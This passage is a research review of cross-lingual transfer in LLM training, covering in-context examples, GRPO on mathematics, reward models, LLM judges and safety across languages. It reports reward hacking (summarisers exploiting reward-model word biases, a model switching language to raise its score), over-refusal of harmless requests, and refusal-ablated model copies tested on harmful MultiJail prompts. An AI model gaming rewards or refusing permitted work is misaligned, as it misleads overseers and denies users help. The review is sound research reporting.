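The choice of source language also mattered less in the larger LLaMA models, because the scores moved closer together. If all 15 sources scored within a point of one another, English could fall from third place to tenth with almost no effect on users. Ye and colleagues saw no such narrowing in BLOOM, which they tested only up to 7.1 billion parameters.

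### Examples in the prompt

Users can also teach a model a task through in-context learning, which means putting a few solved examples in the prompt instead of training the model. *When English Isn't the Best Teacher* (Philippy, Guo and colleagues, June 2026) tested how much the language of those examples matters. It covered six models of up to 4 billion parameters, 18 languages and seven tasks, including mathematics, general knowledge and inference. Each prompt contained four examples in the source language, followed by a question in the target language.

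English examples gave the worst result in about 16% of cases, and examples in the target language gave the best result in only about 24%. Each task had between 7 and 18 languages to choose from, so a given language would come last, or first, by chance in less than 10% of cases. English was therefore the worst source more often than chance would predict, but the target language was still a better choice than a random one.

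The study's most striking figure, a correlation of −0.932 between languages' donor and recipient scores, is less reliable. Philippy and colleagues defined a language's donor score as the average result when it supplies the examples, and its recipient score as the average result when it is the target. Both scores exclude cases where the source and target are the same. The researchers interpret the correlation as evidence that the languages models handle well make poor sources.

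Part of this correlation comes from how the scores are calculated. Suppose a model scores 80 in English, 70 in Spanish and 60 in Thai, whatever language the examples are in.

| Language | Recipient score | Donor score |
|---|---|---|
| English | 80 | (70 + 60) / 2 = 65 |
| Spanish | 70 | (80 + 60) / 2 = 70 |
| Thai | 60 | (80 + 70) / 2 = 75 |

The source language makes no difference in this example, but the correlation is −1. English looks like the worst source only because its average leaves out the easiest target. Dividing by each target's own score, as Turc and colleagues did, would have avoided this. The 16% and 24% figures don't have this problem, because they compare different sources for the same target.

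Philippy and colleagues suggest that English examples may trigger behavior learned in pretraining, while examples in a less familiar language push the model to focus on the pattern of the task, but they didn't test this. They found that similarity between the source and target languages hardly predicted the results. The similarity of the model's internal representations of the two languages mattered more.

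### Reinforcement learning on mathematics

In GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning for mathematics, the model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the answers. Training then makes the attempts that scored above the group's average more likely. The program can check a numerical answer the same way whether the problem is in English or German.

In *Beyond English-Centric Training*, Huang, Ding and colleagues (2025) compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same small Qwen model. They trained it on English problems or on machine translations of them, then tested it in several languages. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

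| Training method | Training language | School mathematics (10 languages) | Harder mathematics (6 languages) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 31.8 | 30.9 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | English | 45.2 | 46.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | Chinese | 46.9 | 39.8 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | German | 46.3 | 30.6 |
| Reinforcement learning | English | 62.7 | 55.7 |
| Reinforcement learning | Chinese | 66.0 | 61.3 |
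| Reinforcement learning | German | 71.5 | 61.4 |

With reinforcement learning, English was the worst of the three training languages on both tests. Even on school mathematics in English, training in German gave a score of 91.0%, compared with 85.8% for training in English. With supervised fine-tuning, the three languages gave similar results on school mathematics, but English was clearly the best on the harder problems.

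Translation quality may explain part of this reversal. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates a full translated solution, so it also learns any clumsy or wrong wording. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own solutions, and the translated problem only has to be clear enough to have the same answer. Huang and colleagues suggest other causes, including the model's freedom to explore different solutions and to reason in a language other than the question's.

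*How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?* (2025) also found that, among the released models it compared, supervised fine-tuning often brought little benefit in Bengali, Swahili and Telugu, or made results worse. Reinforcement learning more often improved results in these languages.

### Apple's study of 11 training languages

The broadest comparison so far came from Apple in August 2026. In *GRPO Beyond English*, Dobler, Scozzafava and colleagues (2026) trained nine models with up to 8 billion parameters in each of 11 languages. They used a program that generates puzzles in many languages, on subjects such as arithmetic, logic and geometry, and makes them harder as the model improves. This way, a model with weak Swahili, for example, didn't start with problems far beyond its ability.

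Training in any of the languages improved results in all the others. The table gives some of the average gains, in percentage points, on new puzzles of the kinds used in training.

| Target language | Gain from training on the target | Gain from the best other source | Gain from English |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | 26.4 | 24.7 (Spanish) | 22.9 |
| French | 25.6 | 24.6 (Spanish) | 21.8 |
| Chinese | 27.5 | 22.6 (Russian) | 20.5 |
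| Japanese | 26.8 | 24.6 (Chinese) | 21.5 |
| Bengali | 30.7 | 25.6 (Telugu) | 22.7 |
| Swahili | 32.2 | 20.5 (Telugu) | 17.3 |

On average across the nine models, English was not the best foreign language to train on for any of the other ten languages, but it was a good choice for all of them, usually within three or four points of the best. The differences were smaller on kinds of puzzle that the models hadn't seen in training. There, training on Thai beat training on English for every test language except English, mostly by less than a point. Dobler and colleagues ran each combination only once, so such small gaps could be due to chance.

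English still had a role in these results, because the models in the table earned extra reward for reasoning in English. For instance, a model trained on Bengali puzzles usually reasoned about them in English. Dobler and colleagues also trained models with a reward for reasoning in the language of the prompt, and compared the two approaches in the five models where both rewards worked.

Reasoning in English was better by 1.3 to 4.1 points, depending on the model. The advantage was much larger in Bengali, Telugu and Swahili than in French, German, Chinese or Japanese. English can therefore be a good language for the reasoning even when it is a poor choice for the problems. But a Swahili speaker who doesn't read English can't check English reasoning, so some developers may accept slightly lower accuracy so that users can follow the reasoning.

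Several models also got much worse at difficult mathematics when their training included no English problems. One 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3 lost an average of 20.7 points in languages other than the one it had trained on. Training on English problems avoided most of this loss, probably because the model had originally learned much of its difficult mathematics in English.

Dobler and colleagues also left out the penalty for drifting from the original model, and they acknowledge that including it might have reduced the damage. The same models often held steady or improved on easier mathematics, so the losses are a good reason to test a model on more than the skill it is being taught.

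### Why the studies disagree

The best source language can change with the task even when the model stays the same. In *Analysing The Impact Of Linguistic Features On Cross-Lingual Transfer*, Dolicki and Spanakis (2021) trained one multilingual model on three tasks. For Bulgarian, the best foreign source was French for labelling parts of speech, Russian for finding names and Thai for natural language inference. English was the best foreign source for labelling parts of speech in Afrikaans, Dutch, Indonesian and Telugu, but it wasn't among the top three for any language in natural language inference.

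Some of that difference may come from the data rather than the task. The inference data were XNLI's translations from English, while the part-of-speech data came from separate collections in each language. In the other studies too, English tends to do worse when the competing training sets are translated from the English one and the tests are also translations. It did best in relation extraction, where people had labelled text in each language and English had the most labelled text in the larger dataset. Researchers comparing languages need either the same content in each language or text originally written in each, and it is hard to get both.

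*Improving Cross-Lingual Transfer for Sequential Sentence Classification in Research Papers* (2026) trained four models to classify sentences from scientific papers. English and Japanese were consistently strong source languages, while French and Russian were among the weakest. Models tended to transfer better from languages in which they had learned the task well. Russian's good results as a source for inference therefore don't extend to every task.

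A model needs enough Urdu text in pretraining to learn a task from Urdu examples, which may be why Urdu did so badly with mBERT. But the amount of pretraining text alone doesn't predict which source language will be best. Ye and colleagues found that English could be a relatively weak source even for a model trained almost entirely on English text.

When training changes the model itself, labels in the target language are usually safer than labels in English. Ye and colleagues found that typically only about two of the 14 other source languages beat the target language. In Apple's study, training on the target language gave the largest average gain for all 11 languages on familiar kinds of puzzle. French lost only one point when Spanish replaced it as the training language, but Swahili lost almost 12 points even with the best replacement. Labels in the target language can therefore matter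 most for the languages that have the fewest.

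## Experiments with reward models trained in one language and used in another

The tasks in the previous section had right answers. A reward model has to learn what kind of answer people prefer, which is less definite, so the best source language may be different.

Wu and colleagues tested this on summaries and on chatbot replies. For summaries, they used a dataset of summaries in German, English, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese that people had rated as good or bad. They trained one reward model per language, then used each one to improve a summariser in each of the six languages, which gives 36 combinations. The summarisers and reward models were versions of mT5 with 3.7 billion parameters. For chatbot replies, they used a small version of Google's PaLM 2 and people's choices between pairs of replies in English, Spanish and Russian.

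The experiments measured success by win rate, how often a judge preferred the aligned model's answer to the same model's answer before alignment. A win rate of 50% means no improvement. The judges were a large version of PaLM 2, GPT-4 and, for English and Spanish only, fluent speakers. The table gives PaLM 2's judgments of summaries chosen by best-of-n.

| Language of the reward model | German summaries | English | Spanish | Russian | Turkish | Vietnamese |
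|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| German | 52.3 | 50.8 | 63.0 | 66.7 | 63.0 | 60.4 |
| English | 56.4 | 55.5 | 66.1 | 70.7 | 67.2 | 63.1 |
| Spanish | 51.9 | 51.2 | 62.4 | 66.0 | 64.4 | 57.5 |
| Russian | 48.1 | 46.5 | 59.2 | 63.6 | 59.0 | 56.3 |
| Turkish | 53.3 | 52.9 | 62.6 | 66.6 | 60.4 | 59.0 |
| Vietnamese | 46.5 | 48.2 | 60.0 | 65.6 | 62.1 | 58.0 |

The English reward model was the best for all six target languages. In 17 of the 30 combinations with different source and target languages, the foreign reward model beat the target language's own. Only four combinations made the summaries worse, and all of them used the Russian or Vietnamese reward model on German or English summaries.

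### English's lead depends on the method and the judge

English did less well in some of the other tests. The next table counts the target languages for which it was the best source.

| Task and method | Judge | English was best for | Best source for the other targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, best-of-n | PaLM 2 | 6 of 6 | – |
| Summaries, best-of-n | GPT-4 | 4 of 6 | Turkish |
| Summaries, best-of-n | People | 0 of 2 | Spanish |
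| Summaries, reinforcement learning | GPT-4 | 0 of 6 | Vietnamese (5), Turkish (1) |
| Summaries, reinforcement learning | People | 1 of 2 | Vietnamese |
| Chatbot replies, best-of-n | PaLM 2 | 3 of 3 | – |
| Chatbot replies, best-of-n | GPT-4 | 3 of 3 | – |
| Chatbot replies, best-of-n | People | 0 of 2 | Spanish |

With reinforcement learning, PaLM 2 also rated the Vietnamese reward model above the English one for every target language except Vietnamese. In German summarization, for example, the Vietnamese reward model had a win rate of 63.9%, compared with 55.9% for the English one. Even with best-of-n, GPT-4 gave the Turkish reward model a slightly higher average win rate across the six target languages than the English one, 62.4% compared with 61.9%.

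The human evaluations are too imprecise to rank the languages. People compared only 100 pairs of answers per combination for best-of-n and 250 for reinforcement learning, so the win rates have standard errors of about five and three percentage points. In English conversations, the Spanish reward model reached 71.4% and the English one 67.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But every reward model that people tested scored above 50%, which is good evidence that reward models transfer between these languages. The evidence that English is the best source comes mainly from best-of-n results graded by language models.

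Transfer also depends on having example answers in the target language. When Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the Turkish summariser on machine-translated English examples, its win rate with best-of-n and an English reward model fell from 67.2% to 47.1%. Reinforcement learning worked better with translated examples and still beat the original summariser in Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, but the German win rate fell to 28.8%. The researchers think tuning the training settings more carefully could have prevented the drop in German.

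### Why a foreign reward model can beat a native one

Surprisingly, an English reward model can choose better Turkish summaries than a Turkish one does. Wu and colleagues suggest that this is because the Turkish reward model is easier to exploit. For example, it may have learned from accidents in its training data to give high scores to summaries containing certain Turkish words. A Turkish summariser could then raise its score by using those words, without writing better summaries. An English reward model may favour certain English words in the same way, but a Turkish summariser rarely uses English words.

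One test of this was to predict each reward model's scores from only the words in a text, ignoring their order. If the predictions are accurate, the reward model is probably relying on particular words. The predictions explained 65% of the variation in scores for text in the reward model's training language and 63% for text in another language. The difference is in the expected direction but very small.

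They also point out that foreign reward models seldom beat the native one when the native one is the judge. This is weak support, because a reward model naturally gives high scores to answers it helped to select. The explanation also applies to every foreign reward model, so it can't account for English doing better than German or Turkish.

### Testing the explanations for English's lead

Wu and colleagues found no property of the source languages that reliably predicted how well a reward model would transfer. The table lists some of their figures alongside each source language's average win rate across all six target languages, using best-of-n with PaLM 2 as the judge.

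| Source language | Average win rate | Ratings used for training | Rank by amount of text in mT5's pretraining | Reward model's accuracy in its own language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 63.2% | 14,031 | 1 | 67.4% |
| German | 59.4% | 8,389 | 4 | 71.0% |
| Turkish | 59.1% | 7,855 | 5 | 73.2% |
| Spanish | 58.9% | 8,741 | 3 | 72.3% |
| Vietnamese | 56.7% | 7,844 | 6 | 71.3% |
| Russian | 55.5% | 7,679 | 2 | 65.7% |

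The amount of pretraining text in a language is a poor predictor, since Russian had the second-largest amount and the worst results. Accuracy, or how often a reward model correctly predicts ratings it hasn't seen, is also a poor predictor. The English reward model was the least accurate of the six on German summaries, at 62.2%, but it produced the best German win rate.

The amount of reward data matches the results more closely than the researchers suggest. They are right that ranking the languages by amount of data doesn't give exactly the same order as ranking them by results, but English had by far the most ratings and the best results, while Russian had the fewest ratings and the worst results. German, Turkish and Spanish change order only because of a half-point difference in win rate. For chatbot replies, the two rankings of the three languages match exactly, with 22,076 training pairs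 in English, 13,714 in Spanish and 2,627 in Russian. English's lead with best-of-n could therefore come partly from having more labels. The number of labels can't explain the results with reinforcement learning, where Vietnamese did best with about 7,800 ratings.

There is little sign that the English labels were better. If English annotators had been more careful or consistent, their ratings should have been easier to predict, but the English reward model had the second-lowest accuracy in its own language despite having the most training data. In the summary dataset, two people judging the same summaries agreed 63% of the time in English and 67% in Spanish, though agreement isn't the same as accuracy and these figures cover only two languages.

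Wu and colleagues also used Google Translate to translate each source language's ratings data into the target language, then trained new reward models on the translations. Over the 30 pairs of different languages, these models had an average win rate of 57.5%, compared with 58.8% for the reward models trained on the untranslated data. About three quarters of that difference came from English.

Translation changes the text but keeps the human ratings, so any advantage that comes from the ratings should remain. On the four targets they share (Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese), English led German by 66.8% to 63.3% with the original text, but German led by 62.2% to 61.5% after translation. English lost its lead even though it still had more ratings, and their quality hadn't changed. Poor translation probably doesn't explain this, because translation programs usually handle English at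 least as well as German. The result suggests that English's advantage here came more from training on English text than from the English ratings. But the comparison relies on one judge, and the differences are only a few points, which another training run might change.

The second explanation, that the methods suit English, is harder to test with this experiment. The researchers checked 123 features of grammar and sound to see whether a reward model transfers better to a language that shares a feature with its training language. Before correction for the number of tests, only four features passed the usual threshold for statistical significance, fewer than the six or so expected by chance. But this check would probably not detect a method that suits English, like the parser that Dyer and colleagues analysed, because such a method could favour English whatever the target language is.

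The reinforcement learning results are a problem for both explanations. The researchers used each language's reward model with both methods, so if better labels or a better-suited method had made the English reward model superior, it should have done well with both. Instead, Vietnamese went from second-worst with best-of-n to best with reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning is less stable, and the researchers didn't tune its settings for each language pair, so the Vietnamese result may not be repeatable.

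The languages also differed in their source material. All six had how-to articles and news, but the news came from different collections, and only English had summaries from the XSum dataset. An English reward model might do well because it learned from a more useful mix of articles. To rule this out, researchers need the same content in every language.

### English originals and machine translations

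Hong and colleagues trained one reward model on their English preference data and one on each of its Spanish, Italian, Korean and Chinese translations. They started from two 3-billion-parameter models, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. To test the reward models, they translated RewardBench, an English collection of prompts with paired answers that covers everyday chat, harder chat, safety and reasoning. A reward model gets a pair right if it gives the better answer the higher score.

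Reward models trained in English beat those trained in the target language by an average of 2.6 to 6.0 percentage points. The table shows the lead in each language, with and without the reasoning questions. It also includes a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 that the researchers report only in an appendix.

| Test language | Llama 3B, all questions | Llama 3B, without reasoning | Qwen 3B, all questions | Qwen 3B, without reasoning | Qwen 7B, all questions |
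|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | +4.3 | +3.5 | +2.6 | +1.8 | −0.9 |
| Italian | +6.0 | +4.9 | +3.2 | +3.1 | +0.9 |
| Korean | +4.3 | +1.4 | +4.3 | +1.7 | +0.6 |
| Chinese | +4.6 | −2.8 | +2.8 | −1.8 | +1.1 |

Much of the lead in Korean, and all of it in Chinese, comes from reasoning questions, many of which involve computer code. The English version of Llama beat the Chinese one by 26.7 points on these questions, but on everyday chat in Chinese, the English versions of Llama and Qwen lost by 14.0 and 11.1 points.

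English's lead nearly disappeared in the larger model, which has 7 billion parameters. English was the best source language only for Korean, while Spanish was the best for Spanish, Italian and Chinese. Ye and colleagues also found that the choice of source language mattered less in larger LLaMA models, so a developer working with a modern chatbot may gain little from choosing English.

Differences in annotation can't explain English's lead in this experiment, because every version of the data has the same labels. More than half of the data came from a collection labelled by another reward model rather than by people. But English was the only version that hadn't been machine-translated. Translation can remove the difference between two answers if the better one was only better written, and it can damage code. Either problem would weaken the other four reward models and make English look like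 a better source than it is.

Turc and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with models trained on translations often beating those trained on the English originals. Differences between the two tasks may explain this. In natural language inference, translation breaks up a misleading shortcut based on shared words, while a reward model depends on details of wording that translation can blur.

Training on translated text may have helped reward models judge Chinese chat. The English reward models did worse on it than all four of the others, including those trained on Spanish and Italian. With the larger Qwen model, the English reward model scored 55.0%, barely better than guessing, and the others scored between 67.9% and 73.5%. Spanish and Italian have no obvious advantage over English for judging Chinese, but all four of the other reward models were trained on machine translations, and the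 Chinese test was also a translation. Hong and colleagues could have tested this explanation by translating the English data into another language and back, as Artetxe and colleagues did for natural language inference.

The English reward models were also useful for training. The researchers had a Qwen model write four answers to each of 10,000 prompts in the target language, used a reward model to pick the best and worst, and trained the Qwen model on these pairs with DPO. GPT-4o then compared the trained model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo. Using the English reward model raised the win rate most in Spanish, by 9.3 points. It did better than the target language's own reward model in Spanish, Italian and Korean, and about as well in Chinese.

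### Does English disturb a model least?

Hong and colleagues argue that English leads because training on English labels leaves a model's internal representations of text mostly intact, while training on labels in other languages damages them.

To measure this, they gave each reward model the same passage in five languages. For each version, the model's last layer produces a long list of numbers, which can be treated as an arrow with a length and a direction. They stacked the five arrows into a matrix and calculated its singular values, σ₁ to σ₅, which describe how the arrows spread out over different directions. Their measure is the share of the largest value:

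f = σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + σ₃ + σ₄ + σ₅)

If all five arrows point the same way, only the first singular value is above zero and f is 1. If they are equally long and at right angles to one another, all five values are equal and f is 0.2. A rise in f during training means the model's representations of the five languages have become more alike.

The English reward models stayed closest to the original model on this measure, and the Korean ones moved furthest towards 1. The changes were larger in Llama than in Qwen. This fits the accuracy results, where English's lead was larger in Llama than in Qwen for every language except Korean, where it was the same in both.

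More similar representations aren't obviously harmful, since a reward model that treats a Spanish answer and its Korean translation alike might transfer better. The measure also can't separate the effect of the language from the effect of translation. Clumsily translated Korean may change a model more than well-written Korean would, so the same experiment with text originally written in Korean could give a different result.

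If the account is right, the remedy would be more text in other languages in pretraining and in the developers' earlier fine-tuning. About 8% of the text used to pretrain the Llama 3 models was classed as multilingual.

### Reward models on multilingual tests

Even if English is the best source language, an English reward model can still work much better for English speakers than for others. In Hong and colleagues' experiment, the English version of Llama scored 90.0% on the English test, 79.3% on the Spanish test and 70.2% on the Chinese.

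*M-RewardBench* (Gureja, Miranda et al., 2024) found a similar gap in released reward models. It translated RewardBench into 23 languages and tested 25 models, all of which did worse on average in the other languages than in English. LLM judges lost about 3% on average. Models that produce a score directly lost more than 8%, as did models trained with DPO, which can serve as reward models because their training implicitly assigns scores to answers. Averaged over all the models, accuracy was highest in Portuguese, at 68.7%, and lowest in Arabic, at 62.8%.

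The translations account for part of the gap. The researchers used Google Translate, then had people check the results and removed items with several errors or concepts specific to English. When they tested ten of the models on a version made with a weaker translation program, scores were 1 to 3% lower, so human translations might have reduced the gap further.

The researchers also asked native speakers to choose between the translated answers. In Spanish, these choices matched the original English labels 80% of the time at first and 98% after the researchers revised the data. Most disagreements were about safety, where annotators preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated those preferences as mistakes and discussed them with the annotators. This makes the labels consistent with the test's purpose, but the 98% isn't independent evidence that Spanish speakers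 share the preferences recorded in English.

Newer models have smaller gaps between English and other languages. According to *mR3*, OpenAI's downloadable model GPT-OSS-120B scored 90.3% on the English test and 89.1% on the 23-language test. But *Lost in Translation* (2026), which tests judges for questions about images, points out that none of the 23 languages counts as low-resource. *Relic* (2025) found that reward models trained on high-resource languages were often unreliable in low-resource languages of India. Wu and colleagues also warn that their results may not hold for languages with less data than the six they studied.

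*mR3* gives some evidence that training only on English has a drawback. It compares two groups of reward models that write out their reasoning before they judge. Both groups are built on the same versions of Qwen3, but one was trained on English data and the other on 100,000 examples in 72 languages.

| Model with 8 billion parameters | English test | 23-language test | 18-language test |
|---|---|---|---|
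| Qwen3 without further training | 88.8% | 86.6% | 82.0% |
| Trained on English | 88.8% | 85.9% | 80.0% |
| Trained on 72 languages | 90.5% | 88.4% | 84.8% |

Training on English left the English score unchanged and slightly lowered the multilingual ones, so it didn't transfer in this case. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of language, because the English data had only 14,000 examples and the multilingual data came from different sources. The multilingual model's higher score in English suggests that its data were better in other ways too. Instructions and reasoning still worked best in English, even for judging answers in other languages.

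### Judges that score languages differently

Most of these studies rely on LLM judges, which may themselves treat languages differently. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores*, Zhou, Resck and colleagues (2026) gave four LLM judges and four reward models the same answers in 23 languages. The LLM judges' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, averaged 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The reward models gave English the lowest scores and tended to give higher scores to languages with less web text (rank correlation −0.81).

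This could make safety filters less reliable. If a developer blocked every answer that scored below a fixed threshold, set at the median score for all languages, one reward model would let through 23% of the English answers in the safety test and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. One answer that accepted the claim that free speech leads to hate speech scored −4.51 in English and would be blocked, but scored +3.57 in Ukrainian and would pass.

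Accuracy tests can miss these differences in scores between languages, because they only check which of two answers scores higher. The usual training loss for reward models, Bradley–Terry, does not prevent them either. It depends only on the difference between the scores of two answers to the same prompt, so a reward model could add 2 points to every answer to a Hindi prompt and none to answers to English prompts without increasing its loss. This explains why the differences can persist, but not why languages with less text get higher scores.

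Zhou, Resck and colleagues suggest that models give higher scores when they are less certain. Scores were higher in languages where the text was harder for a model to predict. But the language still made a difference after the researchers accounted for predictability, and within a single language, chat answers that were harder to predict tended to get lower scores.

Another possible reason is that the judges detect fewer mistakes in languages they handle less well. The researchers scored only the answer that the benchmark marks as worse in each pair. A judge that failed to detect a false claim in Hindi would score a bad answer too high, even if it scored good answers no higher. The test data may add to this effect, because although the paper describes them as professionally translated, Gureja and colleagues made them with Google Translate, which could have made some of the mistakes harder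 to detect.

These findings don't undermine the main comparisons between source languages. Wu and colleagues and Hong and colleagues had judges compare two answers in the same language, so a judge that adds half a point to everything in Turkish would still pick the same winner. Best-of-n and DPO also compare answers to the same prompt. The bias matters when researchers compare average scores between languages. If a chatbot scores 3.5 out of 5 in both Hindi and English, its Hindi answers are probably worse. The bias could also affect reinforcement learning if a model can choose the language of its answer, because switching languages could earn it a higher score.

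Judges may be biased in the other direction when they compare answers in two languages. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) asked seven judges to choose between a right and a wrong answer to questions from a translated version of MMLU. One answer was in English and the other in another language, and the judges had instructions to ignore the language. When the question was in English, most judges favoured the English answer whether or not it was right. When the question was in the other language, some judges still favoured English and others favoured that language.

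*Does the Judge Prefer English?* (Yin, 2026) found no preference for English in four judges that compared English answers with Chinese translations of the same answers. The judges rated most pairs as ties, and when they did pick a winner, they chose the Chinese version more often. The judges in the other study had to pick a winner, which may reveal a bias that ties would hide. Chinese is also a high-resource language, so the result may not apply to Swahili.

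Both studies found that judges were less accurate outside English, which affects win rates. In Yin's tests, presenting the same pairs of answers in Chinese or in a mixture of Chinese and English changed 10.7% to 14.4% of the verdicts. Zhou, Luo and colleagues found that two judges did little better than guessing in Swahili and Yoruba.

A judge's random mistakes pull the win rate it reports towards 50%, much as careless annotators shrink the gap that a reward model learns. Suppose people would prefer the aligned model's answers 70% of the time. A judge that gets 10% of comparisons wrong would report a win rate of 0.70 × 0.90 + 0.30 × 0.10, or 66%. A judge that gets 40% wrong would report 54%. A developer using the second judge in Yoruba could conclude that alignment had barely helped, even though Yoruba speakers would notice a clear improvement.

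## Tests of released models across languages

Most chatbot users know nothing about how developers trained the model. Tests of released models measure whether the finished product works as well for speakers of Thai or Swahili as for English speakers.

Equal treatment across languages can mean several things. Equal protection means a harmful request is no more likely to get a harmful answer in one language than in another. Equal access means harmless requests are equally likely to get a real answer. Researchers call the mistake of refusing a harmless request over-refusal. Equal quality means answers are equally accurate, detailed and up to date.

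A model can meet one of these standards and fail another. Suppose a chatbot answers 5% of harmful requests and refuses 5% of harmless ones in English, but answers 2% of harmful requests and refuses 20% of harmless ones in Thai. Thai speakers are then better protected from harmful answers but are refused legitimate help more often. A model with little ability in a language could get a perfect safety score in that language because it never writes anything coherent. A developer could also close any of these gaps by making the English answers worse, without helping speakers of any language.

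Gaps in quality are the easiest to demonstrate. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) tested four downloadable models on ordinary skills in several languages. All four scored between 7 and 12 points lower in Thai than in English. But scores like these don't show whether safety training widened or narrowed the gap.

### What safety training costs

To find out, Yoon and colleagues compared each released model with a copy that rarely refuses. Another developer had made the copies by removing an internal signal linked to refusals, without any further training. If a model writes clumsy Thai, its copy should too, so comparing the two should cancel out the model's general weakness in the language. The researchers defined two measures for each language:

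safety gain = unsafe answers from the copy (%) − unsafe answers from the released model (%)

safety cost = how often a judge finds the copy's answer more helpful than the released model's (%)

They measured the gain in safety on MultiJail, a collection of 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. In English, for example, the copy of Gemma 3 answered 83.8% of the prompts unsafely and the released model 5.4%, a gain of 78.4 percentage points. They measured the loss of helpfulness on 300 harmless requests that look dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process (a running program). GPT-5-mini judged which model's answer was more helpful, and a score of 50% means it had no overall preference.

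The table gives the safety cost, with the safety gain in brackets.

| Language | Llama 3.3 | Qwen2.5 | Gemma 3 | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 50.1 (22.5) | 28.4 (59.4) | 17.5 (78.4) | 57.4 (72.1) |
| Chinese | 44.1 (21.6) | 34.0 (60.0) | 33.6 (77.5) | 55.6 (72.4) |
| Vietnamese | 51.9 (18.7) | 40.0 (58.1) | 37.6 (76.8) | 47.0 (69.5) |
| Arabic | 54.7 (18.4) | 41.4 (60.0) | 36.9 (76.2) | 44.1 (70.2) |
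| Korean | 53.9 (16.8) | 40.6 (61.3) | 37.6 (76.5) | 43.8 (65.1) |
| Thai | 48.9 (25.1) | 40.9 (56.8) | 38.6 (79.0) | 45.0 (70.5) |

Yoon and colleagues conclude that speakers of other languages consistently lose more in exchange for safety than English speakers do. Their figures support this for two of the four models. The average loss outside English was 19.3 points larger than in English for Gemma 3 and 10.9 points larger for Qwen2.5. It was about the same for Llama 3.3 and 10.3 points smaller for Qwen3.

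The word "cost" is also a little misleading, because most of the figures are below 50%. With Gemma 3, the judge preferred the released model's answers to the copy's in every language, 82.5% of the time in English and 61.4% in Thai. Thai speakers were still better off with the released model, but by less than English speakers were.

Yoon and colleagues suggest that Llama's cost in Thai is close to its cost in English because Meta officially supports Thai. But Meta also supports French, and Llama's cost in French was 60.4%, higher than any figure in the table.

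Refusals account for only part of the extra cost. In one of the three sets of harmless requests, the released Gemma 3 refused 7% of the Thai requests and 1% of the English ones, but its cost was 20.7 points higher in Thai. When both versions answered, the answers usually differed mainly in how practical and complete they were. A Thai speaker could therefore get a polite, relevant answer without knowing that it left out something useful.

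Longer answers explain some of the extra penalty, which fell to 13.3 points for Gemma 3 and 8.0 for Qwen2.5 when the researchers compared only answers of similar length. Most of the difference seems to involve safety, because on everyday requests that don't look dangerous the extra penalty was only 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and about zero for Qwen2.5. Chinese is an exception in Qwen2.5, with a slightly larger extra penalty on everyday requests than on ones that look dangerous.

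Translation doesn't seem to explain the results. Native speakers of Korean and Chinese rated the faithfulness of the translated prompts at almost 4.8 out of 5. When the researchers translated the Chinese, Korean and Thai answers back into English and had GPT-5-mini judge them again, the average cost changed by less than a point.

### Why a low cost can be a bad sign

A safeguard that never engages can't spoil a harmless answer. A model with no working safeguards in Korean would give much the same answers as its copy, so its cost would be about 50% and its gain close to zero. The cost is therefore hard to interpret without the gain.

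Yoon and colleagues argue that this explains Qwen3's smaller loss from refusing harmless requests outside English. The Korean results fit that explanation, since the safety gain was 7 points lower than in English and the released model gave unsafe answers to 10.2% of the harmful prompts, compared with 6.7% in English. But in Vietnamese, Arabic and Thai, the gain was within 3 points of the English figure, while the loss was 10 to 13 points smaller. In these languages, Qwen3's safeguards engaged about as often as in English when a request was clearly harmful. They may have engaged less often only on harmless requests that look dangerous, which is what users would want.

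Small differences in gain also weaken the study's claim that many languages suffer a "double penalty" of weaker protection and less useful answers. For Gemma 3, the gain in Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic and Korean was 1 to 2 percentage points lower than in English, a difference of three to seven prompts out of 315. Gemma 3's answers in these languages were less useful than in English, but the protection was about the same. The clearest gap in protection was in Llama 3.3, which gave unsafe answers to 16.2% of the Vietnamese prompts and 7.9% of the English ones.

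### Harmful requests in ten languages

*Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (Zhang, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 commercial models from the GPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and DeepSeek families on the same MultiJail prompts. Many were small, fast versions. The researchers ran most of the models at four levels of randomness, which gave 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in each of the ten languages, for a total of about 1.9 million answers. GPT-5.2 graded the answers, and its safe-or-unsafe verdicts matched those of two human checkers at least 93% of the time.

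Zhang and colleagues used item response theory because a failure rate alone can't show why a model failed. This method from educational testing estimates pupils' ability and the difficulty of exam questions at the same time. They treated the models as pupils and the prompts as questions.

| Quantity | What it measures |
|---|---|
| Model robustness | How reliably the model gives safe answers in general |
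| Prompt hardness | How hard the prompt is to answer safely in English |
| Language difficulty | How much harder prompts in general are in this language than in English |
| Language-specific gap | How much harder this prompt is in this language than the other quantities predict |

The probability of a safe answer is then

σ( a × [ robustness − (hardness + language difficulty + language-specific gap) ] )

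where a is how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones. This has the same form as the Bradley–Terry model, with a model competing against a prompt. The full version also lets each model's robustness vary by language.

Suppose a is 1, a model's robustness is 2 and a prompt's hardness is 1. In English, the probability of a safe answer is σ(1), or 73%. If Swahili has a difficulty of 0.3 and this prompt has a gap of 0.7 in Swahili, the probability falls to σ(0), or 50%. A mistranslation of this prompt would affect only its gap, while a general weakness in Swahili would raise the language difficulty, which applies to every prompt.

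Without fixed points, the formula could count the same failures as either language difficulty or many separate gaps. The researchers therefore chose 40 prompts whose difficulty changed little between languages and kept the gaps for those prompts close to zero. They also set up the estimation to assign large gaps only where the data clearly support them.

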